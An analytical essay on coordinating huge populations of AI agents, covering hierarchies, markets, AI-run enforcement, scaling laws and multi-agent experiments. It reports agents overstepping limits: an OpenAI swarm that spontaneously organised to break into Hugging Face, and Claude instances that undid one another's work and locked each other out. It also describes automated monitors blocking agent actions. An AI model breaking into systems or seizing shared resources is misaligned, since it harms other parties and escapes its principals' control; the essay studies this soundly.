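# Coordinating very large numbers of AI agents: hierarchies, markets and government by AI

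## The argument and the populations it is about

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, web pages or payments. An agent given the job of repairing a program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. IAPS's *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide from a policy think tank, emphasises that agents reach their goals "with little to no explicit human instruction about how to do so". An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, borrows an account of this relation from Thomas Hobbes, who called the one who acts the "actor" and the one who owns the action the "author". A deal that an agent makes within its authority binds its principal.

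AI companies now run thousands of agents at the same time. They can do this because a model is a file of numbers (its weights) that many machines can load at once. Each running copy is an instance. Instances of the same model share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and their context, the text they are working from, so one can test software while another negotiates a price. What counts as one agent is partly a matter of convention. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, notes that software can be in several places at once and that an agent could vanish and reconstitute itself. She would have the law define the boundary, as it does for companies. Agents that work at the same time and can affect or message one another form a swarm.

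### Ways of coordinating agents

Suppose a thousand agents are building one piece of software with a fixed amount of computing power. In a hierarchy, one agent (the planner) divides the product into parts, assigns each part to a worker and assembles the results. In a market, the agents bid for computing time and the highest bidders run first, without anyone needing to know why an agent bid high. Governance sets rules for what any agent may do, such as a ban on overwriting another agent's files, then checks whether agents comply and acts when they don't. It doesn't assign work. Most real arrangements combine these methods. A company, for example, is a hierarchy that buys and sells in markets under laws.

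Every arrangement has a coordination cost, which is the effort, delay and error involved in fitting agents' actions together rather than doing the task itself. The market version is transaction cost, the cost of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying it outside. AI could lower both costs, so it isn't obvious whether hierarchies or markets would suit agents better.

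### The six steps

The argument concerns populations much larger than a thousand, and it runs as follows.

1. AI agents will be very numerous.
2. Their actions interact: what one agent does changes what others can do, or what they would do best to do.
3. Neither people nor one central planner can direct them all.
4. Markets can do part of the directing, but only under rules that somebody enforces.
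5. Enforcement at the speed and volume of agent activity needs AI systems.
6. Human control of the population therefore comes to rest on human control of the AI systems that govern it.

Human control means people's ability to set the population's goals and rules, to learn what it does, and to change or stop it.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, accepts the first, second and fourth steps. She takes seriously a forecast by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that there will be more agents than people. She expects those agents to deal with other agents and create sub-agents, with effects that nobody yet knows how to predict. She thinks exchange on that scale depends on enforceable rules, beginning with a register of agents and a person or firm who answers in court for each one. If that proves too weak, she would let people sue the agent itself, which would have to hold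 assets to pay damages. Her scheme doesn't require an AI enforcer, but she observes that rules get enforced less often when they cost more to enforce, which partly supports step five.

Step three has much thinner backing. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, discussed it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked whether central planning would be optimal after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever work people can), Erdil guessed "probably not", and added that he didn't think anyone had worked the question through in much detail. The two of them then gave several reasons why planning might go better than it has for humans:

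- Sensors could collect information everywhere and send it to one large system for processing, whereas people have to observe and think in the same head.
- The planning model could be orders of magnitude larger than the models doing the work. A chief executive's brain is no bigger than an employee's.
- Markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, and a developer can shape an AI system's preferences directly.

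On the other hand, they argue, the economy would grow more complex at the same time, so the planner's job would grow along with its abilities. Patel suggested that Apple, with all its present computing power, might well run the economy of ancient Uruk but could not run today's world economy. Step three is still at most a reasonable guess.

Some evidence supports the half of step three that concerns people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants the world to have an AI pause button*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. But a company that accepts the slower pace can keep its human reviewers.

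Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form in groups of agents, states the second step most sharply. When thousands of agents bargain, they converge on going prices and standard terms. The principals each authorised a bargain, but none of them authorised the terms that came to prevail. He also argues that such a society can go wrong faster than anyone can watch, which is the main premise of step five.

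The best support for step five is what one company already does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's account of its own agents in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. A person who judged one decision every ten seconds for 160 hours a month would get through 57,600, so Anthropic would need more than 17,000 reviewers to do the monitor's work by hand. This is a strong case for automated screening, but a weaker one for automated judgement of disputes, which are rarer and can wait longer.

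Step six is an inference from the first five, and neither Hadfield nor Erdil draws it. Baronchelli comes close when he asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together could reach someone with the authority to put it right. The argument is a composite, since none of these authors states all six steps, and someone can accept the early steps without having to accept the later ones.

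### How many agents there are

By Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents that produced a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion about 88 hours after the first agents started.

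OpenAI's 10,000 agents matter more for the argument than Anthropic's 30,000. They could message one another and were working on one problem, so they were a swarm in the full sense. Anthropic's figure counts agents across a platform and doesn't show how many of them ever affected one another.

Forecasts are far higher. Hadfield quotes Zuckerberg as expecting hundreds of millions if not billions of agents, and IAPS reports that industry leaders talk of "millions or billions". AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 one leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each at 50 times human thinking speed.

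Other estimates cover how many human-equivalent "digital workers" existing hardware or spending could support. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated tens of millions for OpenAI alone, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that employs the three, published the calculation as speculative. A few months later, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal website 01.me, estimated 6.8 million for the whole world. One company can hardly have had several times the world's total, so the two calculations must rest on different assumptions, and the method shows where such differences can enter.

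### How to estimate such a number

*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives the general formula: divide the available computing power by the amount that one system uses. The convenient unit is the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. If *T* is the number of output tokens per second that the hardware produces, and *r* is the number that one agent writes per second, then the number of agents running at once is

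*N* = *T* ÷ *r*

OpenAI's mathematics run gives a value for *r*. Its 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Their combined working time was 3.17 billion agent-seconds, so each agent wrote an average of about 41 tokens per second.

*T* can be estimated from Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), which reports that the company's products process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.23 billion per second. That total includes input, and agents read far more than they write. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by mithils3, cites Epoch AI's profile of agentic work, which has 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. At that ratio, one token in 26 is output, so *T* is about 47.5 million per second.

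*N* = 47,500,000 ÷ 41 ≈ 1.2 million

So the traffic Google handled in May 2026 would have kept about 1.2 million agents like OpenAI's running around the clock. That traffic includes every kind of use, so the figure is not a count of agents Google actually ran.

The result is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The same arithmetic would give 3.5 million agents if the traffic looked like Epoch's average query (6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens), and about 230,000 if it looked like Epoch's profile for long-context agents (128,000 input and 1,000 output). Counting only the 19 billion tokens a minute that pass through Google's APIs gives around 300,000 agents, and using the 6 billion a minute that OpenAI (2025) reported for its own API gives 94,000.

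The divisor is no more certain. OpenAI does not say whether the count stayed at 10,000 throughout, or whether the 130 billion tokens include other groups that worked on the same problem. 01.me assumes 57.6 million output tokens in a 160-hour month, which is 100 per second. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* originally assumed about 140 million tokens for one AI workday, then cut that to about 10 million. A revision of that size changes the estimated population fourteenfold for the same number of chips.

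In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that agentic inference capacity (the capacity to run agents, as opposed to training models) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity for 1.2 million agents would grow to a billion in about four and a half years at the faster rate, or seven years at the slower one. Both estimates simply assume that growth continues at the same rate. Weak demand is unlikely to prevent that, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

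The formula counts agents running at once, while Zuckerberg's forecast seems to be about agents that exist, such as a helper for every customer and every tax return. An agent that runs for fifteen minutes a day is active about 1% of the time, so capacity for 1.2 million running agents would serve more than 100 million of them. Step one looks fairly safe if the forecast is read this way. But the difficulty of coordination depends on how many agents are active and affect one another, and that number will be much smaller than the total.

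### One owner or many

Populations of the same size can pose quite different problems, depending on whether one agent or several make the top-level decisions, whether one principal or several give the instructions, and whether the agents come from one AI company (the provider) or several.

| Population | Leaders | Principals | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner and its workers on one job | One | One | Usually one |
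| The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 | Several | One | One |
| Anthropic's trial marketplace of December 2025, where Claude agents traded for employees | Many | 69 | One |
| An open economy of agents | Many | Many | Many |

Steps one and two apply to every row, although a planner can prevent a good deal of interaction by giving its workers separate tasks. Step three changes meaning from row to row, and is much easier to defend for an open economy than for a single company's swarm. When all the agents have one principal, nobody disputes the planner's right to direct them, and the only doubt is whether it is able to. OpenAI's staff did steer their mathematics run from above, moving agents from one problem to another and using Codex, the company's coding agent, to carry useful findings between groups. When there are many principals,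 even a planner of unlimited ability would lack the authority to direct other people's agents, and it would have to get information that their owners have reasons to hide, such as the highest price they would pay.

The same goes for step four. A company that owns all its agents can set up an internal market for computing time if that proves efficient, and can abolish it at any time. Agents with different owners have to trade, because each owner controls things that the others want, and the rules for that trade have to come from outside it. Hadfield's register and liability rules are meant for agents with different owners.

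The opposite is true of steps five and six. Because Anthropic owns the platform, it can have a monitor check every action before an agent takes it, and whoever controls that monitor has considerable power over all 30,000 agents. When agents are spread across several providers, no single monitor covers every action. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. People could then control each platform's governing AI and still have no way to change an outcome that the platforms' agents produced together.

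## Why coordination gets harder as numbers grow

Ten agents can form 45 pairs, a thousand can form 499,500, and a billion can form about 5 × 10^17. In general, *n* agents can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair had to agree on something, each new agent would add work for all the others, and the total work of coordination could grow much faster than the number of agents.

But in working groups, most pairs of agents never message each other. The swarm behind the Hugging Face break-in had about 1,200 agents, and Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* puts their traffic at over 70,000 messages, or about 58 per agent and fewer than one for every ten possible pairs. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. If all of these came from the group of 10,000, each agent sent an average of about three an hour and wrote some 48,000 tokens per message.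 Messages posted to a group have many readers, so the agents had more to read than these counts suggest. A management hierarchy would need even fewer links, *n* − 1 for *n* agents, because every agent except the one at the top reports to just one other.

So the number of pairs only sets an upper limit on how much a swarm loses to coordination. The actual loss depends on how often its agents delay one another.

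### How agents hold one another up

Some work can't be shared. Suppose one agent would need 100 hours to write a program, and 5 of those hours go on steps that have to happen in sequence, such as choosing the overall design and running the final test. Ten agents finish in 14.5 hours and a hundred agents in just under 6. A billion agents still need 5 hours. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If *s* is the share of the work that is serial, then

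speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

and the speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*. With 5% serial work the cap is 20.

The Navier–Stokes run had a step of this kind. Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and verifying it. The whole effort took 105 hours. If adding agents could not have shortened those 17 hours, it could not have made the whole effort more than about six times faster.

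Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and that the serial part often doesn't grow as the job does. If 10,000 agents spend 5% of their time on serial steps and 95% on work they can share, one agent would need about 9,500 times as long to do the same job. Amdahl's calculation applies when extra agents join an existing job, and Gustafson's applies when they bring new work with them, as they mostly would in an economy of a billion agents.

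In Amdahl's formula an extra agent may be useless but it never does any harm. The Universal Scalability Law, which the performance analyst Neil Gunther developed for computer systems, allows for agents that slow the others down:

*C*(*n*) = *n* ÷ (1 + α(*n* − 1) + β*n*(*n* − 1))

*C*(*n*) is the output of *n* agents as a multiple of one agent's. The coefficient α stands for waiting, for example for a test machine that only one agent can use at a time, and β stands for the work of keeping information consistent between every pair of agents. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with a serial share of α.

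If α = 0.02 and β = 0.0001, output peaks near 99 agents, at about 25 times that of one agent. A thousand agents produce only 8 times as much as one, and 10,000 produce slightly less than one. The peak lies at √((1 − α)/β), so β would have to be about 10,000 times smaller for the peak to reach 10,000 agents. These coefficients are illustrative, and the result depends entirely on them.

Economists who study research use a simpler formula, in which output grows as *n*^λ, where *n* is the number of researchers and λ is called the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. When researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, λ is below 1 and output less than doubles. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. He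 considers this very close to what economists find for human teams, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Ord estimates that 10,000 agents produce between 100 and about 630 times the output of one agent, so each contributes between 1% and 6% of what it would produce alone. If the same range held for the stronger model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 88 hours of work by 10,000 agents, or about 100 agent-years, would equal between one and six years of work by a single agent.

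The waste also costs money. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, though nobody outside the company knows what its internal model costs to run. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. A single agent doing the same work over several years, with none of the losses Ord estimates, would have used between $65,000 and $410,000 worth of tokens. On these assumptions, most of the money paid for getting the answer in the same week instead of years later.

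The formulas give very different results for large numbers:

| Agents | Possible pairs | Amdahl's law, 5% serial work | Universal Scalability Law, α = 0.02, β = 0.0001 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 10 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19.6 | 8.3 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 20.0 | 0.98 | 100 | 631 |

(All columns after the second give output or speed as a multiple of one agent's.)

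The Universal Scalability Law and a λ of 0.7 give almost the same answer at 100 agents, but differ by a factor of more than 600 at 10,000. Most of the careful measurements stop at 100 agents, so they can't show which formula is right.

The parameters can also change. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes similar efforts at Cursor, a coding tools company, which returned to a programming job that its earlier swarm had struggled with. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* makes the strongest claim. The writer, who teaches management, had expected that people would have to design how agents work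 together, at least for a while, but now concludes that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

He may be right about many everyday jobs, but better organisation can't remove every limit. An agent waiting for the result of an experiment waits just as long in a well-run team. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to estimate both how fast the supply of research effort will grow and how fast technology will improve people's ability to use a large amount of it at once. There are plenty of estimates of the first. Ord's λ is a start on the second, but it describes only one model at one point in time.

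### Harder problems or faster answers

A small team of agents often beats one agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, a product in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information. On Anthropic's internal test, it did 90.2% better than a single agent running Claude Opus 4. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a team from the benefit of using more tokens.

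Later figures from a different test show a smaller gain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, gives results on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The best single agent scored 83.73% and the multi-agent version scored 86.57%, so the team made about a sixth fewer errors. A single agent's score of 84% leaves a team little room to improve, so this result doesn't show that the advantage of teams is shrinking.

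Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 compares a single agent with teams of 10, 30 and 100. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to 10 improved results much more than adding further agents did. When the agents had two hours, teams of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

The time a smaller team needs to match a larger team's result directly measures λ. If agents didn't get in one another's way, ten of them would need 20 hours to match what 100 did in two. At a λ of 0.7 they would need 10 hours, and at 0.5 a little over 6. Whatever the exact value for Opus 5.5, the extra 90 agents mainly made the answer arrive sooner.

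The Navier–Stokes result looks like a counterexample, since the question had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes it as a massive result, although a controversial one. As evidence about numbers, however, it is weak, because OpenAI changed several things during the run and had no smaller team to compare with:

- It gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, so that some tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth while others looked for a breakdown.
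- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in approximately 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.
- When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched its agents to it.

The second item especially weakens the case for crediting the 10,000 agents. A team of a hundred agents needed about 5,000 agent-hours to produce a result that surprised OpenAI's own researchers. The Navier–Stokes effort took up to 880,000 agent-hours, and for part of the run it could draw on the smaller team's result.

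Brown gives the number of agents little credit. He said he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents, and he thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because it would cost too much. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said. He said the success came from the power of the model. OpenAI has a commercial reason to praise its model, but Brown is also the public face of its multi-agent work, so he had some reason to credit the agents instead. On Ord's estimate, 1,000 agents would have needed between 12 and 18 days instead of less than four. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes Brown as calling the run a "very expensive process" and adding that the cost of running AI tends to drop.

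The futurist Ramez Naam argues from these observations that adding agents helps much more with solving problems faster than with solving harder ones. He compares several possible rates of return. If output grows as a power of input, doubling the output takes four times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2, and 1,024 times with 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount, such as five points on a test. In the worst case, the amount added shrinks with each tenfold increase. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams of agents fits these last two cases, and he doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

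He is arguing against the idea that AI systems could improve AI research so quickly that progress explodes. Forecasts of such an explosion tend to assume far better returns from adding researchers. Naam cites an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which corresponds to a λ of 1. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast at a given level of technology, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. At that value, each extra researcher would make the others more productive. Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 is well below both.

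Naam's evidence supports scepticism about those assumptions better than it supports his forecast for a billion agents. Many of the experiments measure test scores, which can't go above 100%. A curve that flattens near full marks reflects that limit, so it is little evidence about research, which has no maximum score. Extending the curve from 100 agents to a billion also means going ten million times beyond the data. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and that he may have to revise his view. Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished the essay on his blog, raised a different doubt. He suggested that if the models keep improving at the present rate, the returns to running more copies may not matter very much.

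Ord's and Naam's estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Ord's λ describes how much sooner a team finishes, while Naam's lowest rungs describe how much harder a problem the team can solve. A swarm could be hundreds of times faster than one agent and still get stuck on nearly the same problems.

An experiment published on 17 September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley suggests that teams sometimes solve problems that single agents can't. The researchers compared several kinds of collaborating team with individual agents. They gave the individual agents plenty of time and resources, which addresses the main weakness of the Claude Research comparison. According to Understanding AI, the teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks, and a team finished one task that the single agent never completed. Teams helped most on long tasks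 where agents could check their progress along the way.

The teams' advantage is surprising, because one agent with unlimited time could do each member's work in turn. A likely explanation is that models handle very long contexts badly. A single agent's context fills up with everything it has read and written, while a team spreads the same material over many shorter contexts. Epoch AI gave this explanation in 2025 for why several instances can make good use of more tokens than one can. If it also explains the new results, the teams' advantage should shrink as models get better at handling long contexts, or at keeping notes and starting again with a fresh context.

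A second explanation is chance, and it would hold for longer. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. Making many attempts is therefore very useful when something can recognise a correct answer, as a proof checker can in mathematics, but it doesn't help with a problem the model never solves. Attempts by copies of one model aren't fully independent, so the real chances are lower. Still, this explanation would fit the finding that teams do best where they can check progress.

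The difference between speed and ability also matters less when time is short. A company that finds a fault in its software a year after an attacker does has in effect failed to find it. Similarly, an AI research team that runs experiments sooner can train a better model sooner. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he didn't rule out three times. In Amdahl's terms, a limit of three would mean that a third of the work has to happen in sequence, and a limit of 100 would mean only 1%. Naam's figures for OpenAI point towards the lower limit. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Experiments also need chips and time to run, which extra tokens don't provide.

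### Agents with separate tasks

Even if Naam is right about every experiment, a billion agents could still be manageable. The experiments put many agents on one problem, while most of the agents in Mark Zuckerberg's forecast, or in any similar one, would work on separate problems. A hundred copies of an assistant answering a hundred emails don't reduce one another's output, and Naam notes that independent jobs can scale with an exponent of 1.

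Under the Universal Scalability Law, with the coefficients used above, 10,000 agents in a single team produce 0.98 times the output of one agent. The same agents produce about 2,500 times the output of one agent if they are split into 100 separate teams of 100, and about 8,400 times if they are split into 1,000 teams of ten. Output rises because each agent has fewer others to keep up with.

Agents working on separate tasks can still interfere with each other, depending on what they share. The searchers in Claude Research mostly read, so one can't spoil another's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run several instances that edit the same collection of files, so one instance can break what another has just built. Programmers avoid this by giving each instance its own copy of the files, but someone still has to merge the copies. Epoch AI expects the same problem with spreadsheets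 and design documents. It also believes that most economically relevant tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, although it describes the proportion as an open problem. If it is right, much of the agent economy could grow without becoming harder to coordinate.

A simple model from epidemiology helps estimate how much interdependence would change this. Suppose something goes wrong for one agent, such as another agent deleting its file or sending it a false report. Let *R* be the average number of other agents that have to change what they are doing as a result, each of which then disturbs *R* more on average. If *R* is below 1, the total number affected, including the first agent, averages 1/(1 − *R*), which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 100 when *R* is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, a single disturbance can spread through a large part of the population.

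As long as *R* stays well below 1, the number of agents hardly matters. A billion agents have a million times as many mishaps as a thousand agents, but each mishap stays small and local, and there are a million times as many agents to deal with them. Size matters a lot once *R* is above 1, because a disturbance has more to spread through and no single team's planner can see all of it.

Growth in numbers alone can push *R* past 1 if every agent is exposed to every other. Suppose one agent's mishap has a one-in-a-billion chance of disturbing any other given agent. Then *R* is about one in a million among a thousand agents and about 1 among a billion. This is the sound version of the argument from pairs, and its weak point is the assumption that the chance stays the same as the population grows. People in a city of ten million don't deal with a thousand times as many others as people in a town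 of ten thousand. Agents might, since they can send messages with very little effort and a single message board can reach all of them.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents running jobs for a single evaluation divided themselves into teams, although nobody had asked them to form an organisation, and hundreds of them joined the attack. Pathways AI observes that the agents that led, such as the one that first proposed the idea, did so almost purely because of the information they came across and passed on. If the idea spread from one agent to hundreds, rather than occurring to many of them separately, its *R* was above 1, at least at first. However, these agents were unusually receptive because OpenAI had been training its models to cooperate. *R* would be much lower among agents that ignore strangers' messages, or among agents without a common message board.

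So the argument needs less interdependence than the pair count implies. It could hold even if most agents worked in complete isolation. If 99% of a billion agents did, the other ten million would still be a thousand times as many as OpenAI set to work on Navier–Stokes. But if those ten million worked in 100,000 teams of a hundred, and the teams rarely affected one another, each team could have its own planner, and it wouldn't matter that nobody could direct the whole population (step three). The argument requires effects that regularly cross from one team or owner to another, so that managing each team well doesn't produce a good result overall.

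A company that owns all of its agents can largely control how much they affect one another. It can give each team its own files, close the channels between teams and train its models to ignore messages from outside. Agents with different owners are harder to keep apart. Two assistants that want the same doctor's appointment, or two companies' swarms that want the same chips, affect one another without exchanging any messages. Dividing the work more carefully inside each company would not change that.

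## Whether copies of one model coordinate more easily

Employees of a large company differ in education, habits and ambitions, whereas instances of one model have the same skills, tend to react to a situation in the same way, and can pass on what they know by copying a file. If such differences cause most of the difficulty of coordinating workers, copies would avoid most of it. One planner might then direct far more agents than any manager can direct people, which would undermine step three. Ord's estimate puts current swarms no higher than human teams, but the objection is about what copying could eventually allow.

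### Patel's automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel makes the case in detail in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu. He imagines a Google where AI systems hold every job and can do anything a person can.

Such a firm would train an outstanding engineer only once and could then run a million copies. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central model, "mega-Sundar", would sit above them, sending out specialised copies and absorbing what each one learns. It could absorb this through written summaries, the numerical representations that models use internally, or direct changes to its own weights. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion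 a year running this one model, since a single good decision at that level can be worth billions.

This arrangement would remove two familiar management problems. Mega-Sundar would have the whole firm's context instead of the filtered reports a human chief executive sees. The copies would also all want what the chief executive wants, which would avoid the principal-agent problem of employees having their own aims. Coase's theory implies that firms with such low internal costs would grow, and Patel expects them to become much larger than today's. He doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal planning needs an outside check, which profits and losses now provide.

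Some people argue that it makes more sense to treat millions of copies of a model as one agent than to treat a nation as one. A developer can retrain all the copies as if they were a single system, and their values would be much more alike than those of any country's citizens.

Patel gives his essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also concedes that the principal-agent problem would get worse between shareholders and AI managers. The managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing, so a firm could be excellent at coordinating itself and still be very hard for its owners to control.

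The "one agent" view conflates three things that agents can share: dispositions (skills, habits and values), information, and instructions. Copying the weights supplies only the dispositions. A developer can also copy an instance's context, so that the two instances briefly match in every respect. But 10,000 instances with identical information and instructions would do much the same work 10,000 times. To be useful as a team, they need different jobs, which lead them to read different things.

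### Facts that only one agent has

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments that separate these conditions fairly well. In one, four instances of the same Claude model had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. All four agents received some facts that favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that no other agent had, which should have decided the choice in favour of the better option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

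Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, got about 85% right, while groups running the other models got between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The four agents had the same skills and values, so differences in skills or values can't explain the failure.

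Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. When they made every agent post everything it knew at the start, scores rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for groups running GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for groups running Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the agents could reason well with the facts once they had them, but they had been agreeing on an answer before the important facts came out.

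Asking agents to share information was less effective than forcing them to. On a different set of three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents told to share all their information scored 47%, while a single agent with all the information scored 73%. Agents did better with a short procedure in which each spent two rounds offering one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up and voted. Groups running three different models scored between 73% and 80% with this procedure, on tasks where they had scored under 18% without it.

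People often fail at these tasks too, but on the same three tasks, human groups got 39% right after discussion and GPT-4.1 groups got 23%, so being copies gave the agents no visible advantage. Li and colleagues also report that larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. However, each group size had its own tasks, and groups of seven had only five, so the effect of size is less certain than the agents' overall failure.

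Patel could reply that these agents were only talking, whereas the copies in his firm would merge what they know. The forced-disclosure result supports this, since four agents that pool everything do almost as well as one agent with all the facts. But pooling everything takes little computation only when there is little to pool. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 mathematics agents had read all 130 billion tokens the group wrote, they would have read 1.3 quadrillion in total, about 12 days of traffic for all of Google's products. A central model would have to read the 130 billion tokens only once, but a context of a million tokens would hold less than a thousandth of one percent of them.

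Summaries get around this limit by leaving things out, but the writer has to judge which facts will matter to somebody else, a judgement close to the one that the groups of four got wrong. Changing the central model's weights also avoids the limit, and it seems well suited to lasting skills, such as how to repair a certain kind of server. It is less suited to short-lived facts. By the time a model has learned that a customer changed her order this morning, the order may have changed again. Sending internal representations would be faster than writing, though the receiving model would still have to process them. Anthropic observes that for today's agents, passing on context takes about as many resources as acting on it.

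So Patel's merging would probably make a firm much better at spreading expertise, but it would help less with coordination that depends on finding out in time what one agent has just seen.

Merging also assumes that reports from copies are reliable, but an honest copy can still pass on something false that it read elsewhere. Anthropic tested how well one agent copes with an unreliable source by having it choose routes from four scripted reports, one of which contained lies. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the unreliable one by comparing them. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that simply trusted its sources more would do better in the group discussions but worse in this test, so more trust between copies isn't a general solution.

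### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic also gave three instances of one model access to the same program and told each to convert it into a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. With every model tested, the instances soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. They undid one another's work, and in many runs one locked the others out.

The copies' shared dispositions did not help here, and arguably caused the trouble. Each copy was strongly inclined to finish the job its own user had given it, which leads copies with different users to pursue different goals. Kant gives the example of a king who promised to want whatever the emperor wanted. Both wanted Milan, so their shared desire put them in conflict.

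Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or hadn't ended after four hours. In a typical truce, the agents worked out that the others were following instructions too, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. In some runs, though, Mythos 5 locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the 98% overstates the improvement. A more capable model can also do more damage before it reconsiders.

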